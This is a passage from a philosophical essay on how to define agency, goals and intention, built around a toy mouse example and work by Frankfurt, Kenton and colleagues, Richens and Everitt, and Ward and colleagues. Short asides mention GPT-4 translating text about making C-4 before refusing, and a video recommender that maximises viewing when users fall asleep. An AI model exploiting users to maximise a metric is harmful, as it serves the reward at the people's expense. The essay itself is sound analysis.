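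This supports calling the toy an agent, since gravity corresponds to the first controller. But Frankfurt also distinguishes guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism that isn't the agent. If the second controller were a person with a remote control, she would be guiding the toy, and we wouldn't credit the toy with her purposes.

Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two examples conflict. The 1969 argument requires Jones to perform the action whether or not Black intervenes. But if Black took over Jones's brain, Jones would no longer guide his own behaviour, so on the 1978 view the action wouldn't be Jones's. Jones could therefore have avoided performing it. Di Nucci considers the objection that Black might interfere only briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel at a motorway exit and then lets the driver carry on.

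He also remarks in a footnote that, on the 1978 view, Black seems to take part in what happens even when he does nothing, because he could still correct Jones. This is awkward for anyone who defends the toy by appealing to the coasting driver. If being ready to intervene gives the second controller a part in the toy's movements, it should also give Black a part in Jones's action, but Frankfurt's 1969 argument relies on Black playing no part. It may be better to accept that Black does play a part. A driving instructor with her own pedals has some part in an uneventful lesson, but the pupil is no less responsible for how he drove.

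Other philosophers have developed Frankfurt's idea of guidance to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions, although *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the existing versions have problems.

### Holding the actual mechanism fixed

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed identifying the process that actually led to the action, keeping it fixed, and asking whether it would respond to reasons in other circumstances. They set Black aside because he wasn't part of that process. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, Fischer (2012) calls this an "actual-sequence" approach, on which responsibility doesn't require the freedom to do otherwise.

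Fischer and Ravizza's standard requires a mechanism to recognise reasons in a regular way and, in at least one possible situation, to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The first requirement is stricter than anything in the adaptation definition. The second is as permissive as the rule for drawing an arrow in a mechanised graph, which also needs only one context.

Their proposal gives the expected answer about Jones, because without Black, his own deliberation would have led him to act differently if he had had good reason to. On an ordinary day, the mechanism that moves the toy is the first controller. If we keep that controller in charge and move the cheese to the left, the toy still goes right. So the process behind its movement doesn't respond to reasons, although the toy as a whole passes the agency test.

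But this result depends on how we describe the mechanism. "The first controller" doesn't respond to the cheese, but "the first controller with the second one checking it" does, and both descriptions are true of what was in the toy that day. The Jones case has the same problem in reverse, since "deliberation under Black's supervision" would have led to the same action whatever his reasons. Mechanisms have no agreed boundaries, and it would be circular to draw them to get the verdict we already wanted.

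A rule that includes only the components that did something would still include the second controller, which compared the two directions and determined that it didn't need to take over, and Black, who was watching for the twitch. A stricter rule that requires a component to help *produce* the movement would exclude both, but it would also exclude the coasting driver and the attention of the woman on her way to work.

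Ownership seems a better guide. Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. This gives sensible answers in both cases, because the woman's attention belongs to her and Black doesn't belong to Jones. The toy's second controller would count if it was part of the toy, but not if it was someone with a remote control. But to apply this test, we must already know which parts make up the agent, and the adaptation definition was supposed to help us find that out.

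A third reply is that we don't need to find a single correct boundary. The experimenter can model the two controllers and the switch between them as separate variables, then set the switch so that each controller runs the toy in turn. Only the second adapts. We can consistently say that the toy is an agent and that its first controller isn't, just as a company can be an agent although its cash register isn't. This is a good answer about what the toy can do, but it leaves open whether the idle controller helps explain what the toy did on an ordinary day.

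Carolina Sartorio has raised an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on the boundaries. As *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* explains it, responsiveness is a fact about what a mechanism would do in other circumstances, so it isn't part of what actually happened. If responsibility depends only on what actually happened, responsiveness can't be what makes someone responsible.

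This objection is weaker against the adaptation definition, which is explicitly about what a system would do. The objection does apply to the idea that an agent's output is "moved by reasons", which Kenton and colleagues use to motivate the definition. If someone removed the toy's second controller and the cheese stayed on the right, the toy would move exactly as before but would no longer count as an agent.

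## Is a fixed policy that happens to be optimal an agent?

A toy mouse that always goes right does well as long as the cheese is usually on the right, just as the rock does well as long as the pipe is the right width. The adaptation definition excludes both, because neither would behave differently if the cheese were usually on the left or the pipe were a different width. But a policy may also stay the same because the experimenter never tried a change that would make another policy better, because she could not make such a change, or because the policy is a rule that already covers everything she tries.

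### Testing too narrow a range

Going right is best whenever the mouse is more likely than not to keep its footing (*p* > 0.5) and the cheese is more likely than not to be on the right (*q* > 0.5). Suppose the experimenter tries *p* = 0.6, 0.75 and 0.99 with *q* = 0.55, 0.8 and 0.95. A mouse that always picks the better direction goes right in all nine combinations, and so does the toy. More experiments in this range won't help, because both hypotheses give every possible result the same probability:

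$$\frac{P(\text{mouse} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{toy} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{mouse})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{toy})} \times \frac{P(\text{mouse})}{P(\text{toy})} = 1 \times \frac{P(\text{mouse})}{P(\text{toy})}$$

If she began with even odds, she will still have even odds after a million rounds.

This is a problem for the experimenter, not the definition. The two systems differ, since only the mouse would turn left if *q* fell to 0.1, and Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes that the experimenter can make such changes. Someone who watches an animal in a stable habitat, or a firm in a steady market, often can't make them.

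An agent that chooses imperfectly is easier to recognise. If a mouse went right 95% of the time at *q* = 0.95 but only 70% of the time at *q* = 0.6, we could easily tell it from the toy without leaving the range. Only a perfect optimiser is indistinguishable from a fixed rule here, so the theorem's assumption that agents always choose the best response creates the worst case of this problem.

### When nothing calls for a change

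Now suppose the cheese is fixed to the right-hand square, and the experimenter can change only its size. Because the mouse usually keeps its footing, going right is best in every setting she can produce, so she cannot test whether the mouse would adapt if going left were better.

Jørgensen and colleagues would call this mouse a trivial agent. Like their non-trivial agents, it always adopts a best response for its utility *U*, whatever the setting $\tilde c$ of the other mechanisms:

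$$F(\tilde c) \in \arg\max_{\tilde s}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s, \tilde c}[U]$$

Here $F(\tilde c)$ is the rule the system adopts in that setting, and $\tilde s$ ranges over the rules it could have adopted. The mouse counts as trivial because its rule is the same in every available setting. With "amount of cheese" as the utility, the definition gives the following results for the mouse and the toy.

| What the experimenter can change | Hungry mouse | Toy that always goes right |
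|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the cheese | trivial agent | trivial agent |
| Also which side the cheese is on | non-trivial agent | not an agent with this utility |

In the second row, the toy is still a trivial agent with some other utility, such as one that values every outcome equally. Jørgensen and colleagues say that describing a system this way makes no false predictions, but only because its predictions are empty. "The toy wants cheese" is a riskier description because it is correct while the cheese is bolted down but wrong once someone moves it.

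The word "trivial" describes the first row accurately, but it doesn't distinguish the mouse from the toy, or from a rock in a pipe whose width never changes. The one-sentence definition does better because it isn't limited to changes this experimenter can make. The mouse would adapt if someone with a spanner moved the cheese.

A true counterexample would be an agent for whom no change could make another policy better. A woman who never lies, whatever the consequences, is plainly an agent, but she isn't a counterexample, because she would still adapt which words she uses. If her listeners started to take "yes" to mean "no", she would say "no" where she used to say "yes". She values telling the truth, and which words tell the truth depends on how other people understand them.

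### A rule that reads the situation

A toy with a fixed rule can also vary what it does. Suppose it has two gauges that show *p* and *q*, and it goes right if (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) is at least zero and left otherwise. It makes the best choice every time, and it changes direction when the experimenter moves the cheese.

If the experimenter models the gauges as things the toy observes, the toy's policy is the whole rule. This rule stays the same wherever the cheese is, so she finds no agent. If she leaves the gauges out of her model, the policy she measures is just "go right" or "go left". That policy changes with the cheese's location, so she finds an agent.

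If she reverses the cheese gauge, so that it shows 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1, she can see the difference between this toy and a mouse that learns from experience. The table gives each system's direction and its chance of getting the cheese when *p* = 0.75, after the mouse has had time to learn.

| | Toy that always goes right | Toy with gauges | Learning mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually right (*q* = 0.9) | right (0.70) | right (0.70) | right (0.70) |
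| Cheese usually left (*q* = 0.1) | right (0.30) | left (0.70) | left (0.70) |
| Cheese usually left, gauge reversed | right (0.30) | right (0.30) | left (0.70) |

The toy with gauges will keep failing as long as the gauge is wrong, because it never checks the reading against what happens next.

The mouse also has a fixed rule for learning from what it eats. If someone made cheese taste foul to it, it would learn to avoid cheese and never correct the mistake, so no system adapts at every level. But altering the mouse's taste changes its goal, while reversing the gauge changes only the toy's information about how to reach its goal. The mouse also learns from the results of its own moves, whereas the gauge shows the same reading whatever the toy does. The definition is about how a system responds to a change in what its actions do, so this seems to be the right way to distinguish agents from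 other systems.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* also excludes devices that can't adapt when their actions start to have different effects, but it grades the adaptation of systems that can, from contextual to parametric to reflective. A language model that adjusts its answers to the conversation without changing its parameters adapts contextually. A robotic gripper that updates its parameters after dropping things adapts parametrically, and a person who gives up trial and error for an explicit method adapts reflectively. The paper rates a thermostat's adaptation as "none" because it follows fixed temperature thresholds. The toy with gauges would presumably get the same rating, since its rule is fixed too.

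### Thermostats and the people who make them

A thermostat is a familiar example of such a fixed rule. It reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold, so they conclude that a thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

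They reach the same verdict about programs trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen and in general won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so it usually isn't an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, though they admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient.

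Roman Leventov objected online that most readers think of agents as physical objects, and that a thermostat plus its history is a strange sort of object. Calling that combination an agent does stretch ordinary language, but it helps explain why the thermostat works. A rock that rolled into a pipe and an identical rock that a plumber chose to block it would both stop the water, but only the plumber's rock would have been a different size if the pipe had been wider.

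In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He then suggested calling something a "proper agent" if it is agentic in itself and doesn't merely inherit agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't. He called these thoughts half-developed.

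The suggestion is useful because almost any tool passes the test once we include its maker. A hammer's maker would have given it a different head if nails had been different. If every hammer is part of an agent, it helps to ask where in the larger system the adapting happens.

### Is the designer a reverse fink?

The designers' role resembles a well-known problem about dispositions. On the simple account, a wire is live if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin, in 1994, imagined a device attached to a dead wire that senses when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes it live. Current would flow if anything touched the wire, so the simple account says it is live now, but it isn't. The device is a *reverse fink*, because it supplies the disposition only when someone tests for it. (An ordinary fink would make a live wire dead when someone touched it.)

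Calling the thermostat by itself an agent because its designers would have changed it would be like calling the dead wire live. The ability to adapt would come from outside the thermostat, and only because of the test. Kenton and colleagues avoid this mistake by attributing agency to the larger system. The same approach seems right for the wire, which is dead by itself but, together with the device, will reliably shock anyone who touches them.

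The comparison isn't exact. Martin's device changes the wire that someone is touching, but the designers would have built a different thermostat years earlier instead of changing the one on the wall. This makes the case for calling the existing thermostat an agent even weaker than the case for calling the wire live.

David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Roughly, an object has a disposition if it has some internal property that would help cause the response, provided the object kept that property for long enough during the test. The dead wire has no such property, since current flows only after the device has altered it. Likewise, the thermostat does not adapt if we hold its insides fixed and reverse the heater.

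If applied carelessly, this repair would also rule out the mouse. The mouse's brain changes when it learns that the cheese has moved, so if we held its whole brain fixed, it would keep going right. We have to hold fixed the mouse's ability to learn and let its current policy change, just as we would hold a reinforcement-learning system's training algorithm fixed and let its policy vary. So Lewis's repair works for agency only if we can say which parts of a system learn and which parts only store the result. This is easy for software with a separate training program and harder for an animal.

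### Habits in rats and people

An animal contains both the frozen policy and the process that could revise it. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1980s with two experiments that closely resemble mechanism interventions. They call behaviour *goal-directed* if it depends on what it brings about and how much the animal wants that result, and *habitual* if the situation triggers it regardless.

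The first experiment is *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the same food away from the lever, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. They put the rat back with the lever but deliver no food, so it can't discover during the test that pressing now produces something unpleasant. If it presses less than a rat whose food was never paired with sickness, it must be combining what it knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food.

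Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that the result depended on how long the rats had trained. After the devaluation, rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less, but those that had earned it with 500 kept pressing about as much as their controls, even though they no longer wanted the food.

*Contingency degradation* leaves the food alone and changes what the lever does. The experimenters start giving free food, at the same rate at which pressing earns it. What pressing adds is

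$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

If a press and a moment without a press each bring food with probability 0.05, Δ*P* is zero and pressing is pointless. This is like making the ice so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either square, whichever way it steps. A goal-directed rat presses less, even though it gets at least as much food as before.

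Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1998 that such behaviour is controlled by both a habit mechanism and a goal-directed process. The goal-directed process learns what an action leads to and how valuable the result is. Preliminary studies of brain damage in rats suggested that different areas of the cortex support these two kinds of learning. In the mouse's graph, devaluation tests the arrow from the cheese to the policy, and degradation tests the arrow from the ice to the policy.

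Results in people are less consistent. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. Volunteers who had trained for one day cut back on pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for three days didn't. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training did not produce habits. The effect of overtraining in people is therefore doubtful, at least over the short periods that laboratories can manage.

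A rat that presses for unwanted food fails the psychologists' test but can still meet the adaptation definition. The psychologists require the rat to change at once, before it has experienced the new consequences of pressing, whereas Kenton and colleagues give a system time to learn. An overtrained rat that kept pressing and kept getting sick could still learn to stop. The rat is therefore an agent by the adaptation definition even while it acts from habit, although the habit itself is not an agent. The psychologists' test is better for finding out whether the rat is pressing *for the sake of* the food today.

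### What an adaptable system must know about the world

A system that can respond well to many changes without practising each one seems to need some knowledge of how the world works, but this is hard to prove. A theorem from 1970 is often summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the "model" in that theorem may be a policy that takes the same action in every state, so the toy that always goes right could qualify.

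Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove something more informative. They consider an agent with one decision and a known utility, and they allow changes to any variable in its environment, including random mixtures of changes. The agent is told which change is in force and responds with a policy. Its *regret*, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If its regret is at most δ under every such change, then its policies are enough to work out an approximate causal model *P′* of everything that affects its utility, with

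$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

for each variable $v_i$ given its direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for all but some finely tuned environments.

*Math for AI safety* illustrates the method with a choice between two treatments, but the mouse will do. Suppose the floor is dry, so the mouse goes where it chooses, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The experimenter doesn't know *q*. She announces that with probability *r* she will put the cheese on the left, and otherwise she will leave it where it is. The cheese is now on the right with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, so the mouse should switch from right to left when this falls below one half, at

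$$r^{*} = 1 - \frac{1}{2q} \approx 0.444$$

She raises *r* until the mouse switches, at *r*\*, then solves for *q* = 1/(2(1 − *r*\*)) = 0.9. She told the mouse *r*, but it could only have switched at the right point if something in it reflected *q*. A mouse with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between *r* = 0.39 and *r* = 0.50, and she would estimate *q* as between 0.82 and 1.

The floor has to be dry because the theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the agent's utility through its environment. On the ice, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects its meal. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025. The theorem also excludes tasks in which no change to the environment alters the best policy, so the mouse with the bolted-down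 cheese needn't know anything about its environment.

The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Its agents receive instructions such as "reach this state, then that one", and the *depth n* of a goal is the number of steps in the longest such sequence. If an agent achieves every goal of depth up to *n* with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, its policy determines each of the environment's transition probabilities *P* to within

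$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.09 when *n* is 51 and about 0.02 when *n* is 1,001.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a mouse can either go left first and then keep its footing on at most *k* of its next 20 attempts at a certain step, or go right first and then keep its footing on more than *k* of them. If it keeps its footing 75% of the time, "more than *k*" is the likelier outcome up to *k* = 14, and "at most *k*" is likelier from *k* = 15. An ideal mouse therefore switches its first move from right to left at *k* = 15, and 15/20 equals 0.75, its probability of keeping its footing.

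Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

They also prove that an agent interested only in the immediate result of its next action needn't contain any such model. No procedure can extract even rough transition probabilities from the policy of an ideal agent of this kind. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two goals could reach exactly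 one half, and its choices would reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. His version applies even to an agent that can't see which state it is in, because the goals still refer to the real states and the agent has to know which goal is more likely to be achieved.

### Do the theorems rule out lookup tables?

A toy could have no gauges and no ability to learn, only a list that gives a direction for each value of *r* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The direction is "right" up to 0.44 and "left" from 0.45. Anyone who reads the list can work out that *q* lies between 0.89 and 0.91. The toy therefore contains a model of the world in the sense of the 2024 theorem, to within the precision of its list.

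So the theorems don't exclude lookup tables. They show that a sufficiently good policy carries the same information as a model, and a table can carry that information too. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The phrase "world model" is loose enough to cover a model that is only encoded. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy for choosing actions can be regarded as implicitly containing one.

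The theorems also don't strictly exclude luck. Both papers say that the agent must have *learned* its model, but the proofs concern only the finished policy. If someone filled in a table by tossing coins and every entry happened to be right, the table would determine a correct model that nobody had learned. With a thousand rows, the chance of this is about one in 10³⁰¹, so in practice we can infer that a good table came from someone or something that knew the facts. Whoever wrote the toy's list knew them, just as the thermostat's designers knew what heaters do.

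Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give a practical argument against counting lookup tables as agents. They require an agent to build a model of the world and use it to compare possible actions and choose the best. A table could imitate this in principle, but in a complex environment it would need an entry for every combination of circumstances. For anything new, it could only interpolate from similar entries. They accept that outside quantum physics the difference is one of degree, because systems that model the world also rely on similarities to past cases.

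The numbers support them. Cifuentes shows that the agent need only handle goals that offer two alternatives, and that the number of such goals of depth *n*, in a world with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, grows as

$$2^{2n|S||A|}$$

With three squares, two moves and a depth of five, this is about 10¹⁸ goals, if we ignore constant factors. But this is the number of goals a generally competent agent can achieve. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only *n* goals at a time, so a modest table covering just those goals would also reveal the transition probabilities. The breadth of the agent's abilities makes a table impractical, and the presence of a world model doesn't by itself imply that breadth.

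A system can also contain an accurate model and still not adapt. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the toy's list still describes a world where *q* is 0.9. The general agents of the 2025 theorem can have the same weakness, since they may pursue any goal well in one environment but never update their policy when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues note that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent that could achieve every goal in a fixed world might not know which of two simultaneous features causes the other, but it would need to know this if someone interfered with them.

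Both theorems also describe an agent that is told about the change or the goal. The toy with gauges gets its information this way, and its success depends on the gauges being right. Richens and Everitt argue that providing this information doesn't weaken their result, because a system that can manage without it could ignore it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* instead studies agents that see only their own history of actions and observations, so anything they know about their present environment has to be in their memory. Their situation is closer to that of a mouse that goes to the wrong square and finds that the cheese has moved.

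## What if several goals would each explain the same behaviour?

Once we know that a system is an agent, we can ask which goal motivates it. The mouse with two feeders had two ways to get one thing it wanted. Suppose instead that it wants two things and can get both with one move. Going right brings cheese and water, worth 1 each, and going left brings a nap, worth 0.5, so the mouse goes right. There is no ice, so it ends up where it chooses.

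An obvious way to find out whether an agent goes right for the cheese is to ask whether it would still go right if it were going to get the cheese anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) begins with a rough test of this kind. An agent that chooses one action over another intends to cause an outcome if the other action would become just as good once it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

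The test gives a strange result for the mouse.

| What the mouse gets whichever way it goes | Value of right | Value of left | Mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0.5 | right |
| cheese | 2 | 1.5 | right |
| water | 2 | 1.5 | right |
| cheese and water | 2 | 2.5 | left |

The mouse still goes right if we guarantee only the cheese or only the water. If we test the outcomes one at a time, we have to conclude that neither is a goal and that the mouse goes right for no reason.

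The test fails because the mouse has more reason to go right than it needs. If the nap were worth 1.5, the mouse would still go right, because right is worth 2. But guaranteeing the cheese would then raise the value of left to 2.5, so the cheese would pass the test, and so would the water.

### Guaranteeing several outcomes at once

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a case with the same structure. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He wants both dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The one-at-a-time test therefore implies that he didn't intend to kill anyone.

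Their definition therefore allows us to guarantee several outcomes together. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the variables *O* if some set *O′* that includes *O* meets two conditions:

1. If the variables in *O′* had the values that *a* would give them, some alternative *a′* would be at least as good as *a*:

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \mid O' \text{ as under } a)$$

2. No smaller set taken from *O′* meets condition 1.

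Here *EU* is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs, and *REF*(*a*) is the set of alternatives with which we compare *a*.

For the mouse, the set {cheese, water} meets condition 1, because 2 is less than 2.5. Guaranteeing only one makes left worth 1.5, which is less than 2, so the set also meets condition 2. The mouse therefore intends to affect both. If going right also rang a bell that the mouse didn't care about, adding the bell to the set would break condition 2, so the bell would count as a side effect.

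Which outcomes an agent intends can depend on the alternatives. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3. The work itself is worth −1 to him. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents, which is worth 2, instead of impressing his girlfriend, he intends only to impress her. This seems right, since "why did he take that job?" can mean "rather than no job" or "rather than the other one".

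So far the definition covers only which *variables* an agent intends to affect. To intend a particular outcome, the agent must also consider it possible and expect no higher utility from any other possible outcome for those variables. Getting the cheese and water meets these conditions, since going right always brings both. But if the mouse sometimes found a double helping of cheese, that would be the only amount of cheese it intended to get. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) objects that a good outcome might be merely sufficient rather than the best. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the outcome is uncertain.

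Ward and colleagues drop the requirement that the outcome be the best one. They instead ask which outcomes the agent intends in which *settings*, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in setting *e* if there is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, a set of settings for each variable in *Y* (with *e* in the sets for *O*), and an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

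$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

and no smaller sets of variables or settings would do. On the right-hand side, the agent follows $\hat\pi$, but each variable in *Y* takes the value it would have had under π, in its chosen settings only. *W* stands for all those sets of settings.

If nothing is left to chance, there is only one setting, and the calculation for the mouse is the same as before. Now suppose a keeper puts cheese on both sides one day in ten, and the mouse can't predict which days. Guaranteeing the cheese on those days changes nothing, so the rule about smaller sets excludes those days. The mouse intentionally causes itself to get cheese on the other days, but not on the keeper's days.

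Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that it believes it can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition lacks this property. Ward and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time and does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. The program can't make the user fall asleep, but under the earlier definition, the only viewing it intends to cause is viewing while the user is asleep.

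Testing sets of goals still misses some goals when one leads to another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades and a job equally, and who will get the job if she gets the grades. The mouse has the same problem if water flows only when it takes the cheese. Guaranteeing the cheese then brings the water too, which makes going left worth 2.5. The cheese alone is therefore enough, so the pair is no longer the smallest set and the water counts as unintended, even though the mouse values it just as much. Ward and colleagues use the same rule about smaller sets, so their definition gives the same answer when no outcome depends on chance.

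Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, separate from the grades. For the mouse, we could separate the taste of the cheese from the act of taking it. Guaranteeing the taste doesn't open the tap, so the taste and the water now form a smallest set, and the mouse intends both. This works, but the modeller has to notice that the variable is missing.

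### Testing goals through behaviour

To apply these definitions, we must know what the agent values. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which the agent must change its policy when an experimenter guarantees the outcomes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy and departs from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better.

Ward and colleagues apply it to a program that learned to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program instead, it still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program didn't intend to get the coin, though they admit that checking every set of outcomes is infeasible. Even without those checks, they add, the result shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

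That last step needs care, as the mouse example shows. The mouse still goes right when we guarantee the cheese, even though the cheese alone, worth 1 against 0.5 for a nap, would be enough to make it go right. An unchanged policy shows that the agent has enough reason to act without the guaranteed outcome, but not whether that outcome would also have been enough. We have better evidence about the program, which ignored coins in other parts of the level.

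Guaranteeing an outcome can also change more than the experimenter intended. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or put more weight on avoiding harm. A similar problem could arise with a mouse if the free cheese were salty and made it thirstier.

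### Moving the cheese

In the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues, the experimenter can do more than guarantee outcomes. She can move the cheese to the left and leave the water on the right. The right side is then worth 1 and the left 1.5, so the mouse goes left. Moving only the water has the same effect. She can therefore find an arrow from the cheese to the mouse's policy, and another from the water, by changing one thing at a time. If there were a third reward worth 1 on the right, the right side would still be worth 2 and the left 1.5, so she would have to remove that reward first, as she did with the spare feeder.

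Both arrows are terminal edges, which mark what an agent values for its own sake. The mouse's response doesn't depend on any further effects of the cheese or water, and it disappears if the mouse gets the same things whichever way it goes. The algorithm therefore labels both the cheese and the water as utilities. It also labels the water a utility in the version with the tap, because the mouse changes direction if the experimenter reverses the tap. Water then flows only when the mouse leaves the cheese alone, so going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 1.5.

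However, the algorithm also labels the nap a utility. When there is no cheese or water, the mouse goes wherever it can nap, so its policy responds to the nap in some contexts. But the nap was a reason *against* going right. The definitions of intention exclude it, because guaranteeing that the mouse would miss its nap makes going left less attractive.

Terminal edges thus identify everything the mouse values, while the definitions of intention identify what it was trying to get by going right.

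### Which reason moved the mouse this time?

We might still want to know whether it was really the cheese or the water. Courts face this question when a boss fires someone both for poor work and out of prejudice. According to *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (Verstein, 2018), they increasingly find for the worker only if the boss would have acted differently without the prejudice. Under this but-for test, the worker loses if either motive alone would have been enough, even though the test also implies that the poor work didn't cause the firing.

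Verstein's *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* lists the but-for test as one of four widespread legal standards. Under the others, a motive must be the primary one, the sole one, or simply one of the motives. The mouse's goals of getting cheese and getting water each meet only the last standard. People who disagree about "the" reason for an action may therefore be asking different questions.

A similar problem arises in explaining which reasons a belief rests on. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an account on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. Someone with two good reasons might keep the belief after losing either, so on this account it would seem to rest on neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives the more sensible answer that the belief rests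 on both reasons if each is enough to cause it and does so in the normal way.

Moral philosophers have more reason to want a single answer, because they want to know whether someone deserves praise. In *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, Fearnley (2022) imagines a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to help people and to advance her career, where either motive would be enough. Barbara Herman's test considers circumstances in which the motives conflict. If the politician would stay away once the press planned to call her a hypocrite, her good deed depended on the lucky fact that helping also suited her career. Benjamin Ferguson points out that we could instead imagine that volunteering made no difference to her career. Herman's test corresponds to moving the cheese to the other side, and Ferguson's to guaranteeing it on both sides.

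Setting the motives against each other can show which is stronger. Suppose the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1. If we moved the water to the left, the mouse would still go right, by 2 to 1.5, but if we moved the cheese instead, the mouse would go left. Cheese is then the stronger goal, but the water may still have played a part when both were on the right. Fearnley uses such comparisons to judge how robust a good motive is. That seems a better use for them than picking out the one motive that operated.

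It seems possible for someone to have several motives and be moved by only one, although *Kant on duty in the groundwork* reports that Noa Latham denies this makes sense. Suppose one mouse habitually heads for cheese and another for water. Like the toy with two controllers, both have a backup that steps in only to prevent the worse choice. Apart from ties, both mice choose the same direction as an ordinary mouse wherever we put the cheese, water and nap. No test of where they go could distinguish them, but it is natural to say that cheese moved the first mouse and water moved the second.

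One could reply that water was also a reason for the first mouse, since the mouse would have gone right for water if there had been no cheese. Marshall Swain made a similar proposal about beliefs, and Joseph Tolliver answered with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she somehow kept both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the period could support her belief about the length. That doesn't mean she now believes the length *because* of the period, since a reason that would have taken over need not be one she is actually relying on.

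To find out which reason operated in either of these mice, we would have to look at the process that produced the movement. If an ordinary mouse simply adds the value of the cheese to the value of the water, we won't find just one reason. The cheese and the water have the same role, like two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and the mouse goes to the right for both reasons.

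## Does the verdict depend on how a system is divided into variables?

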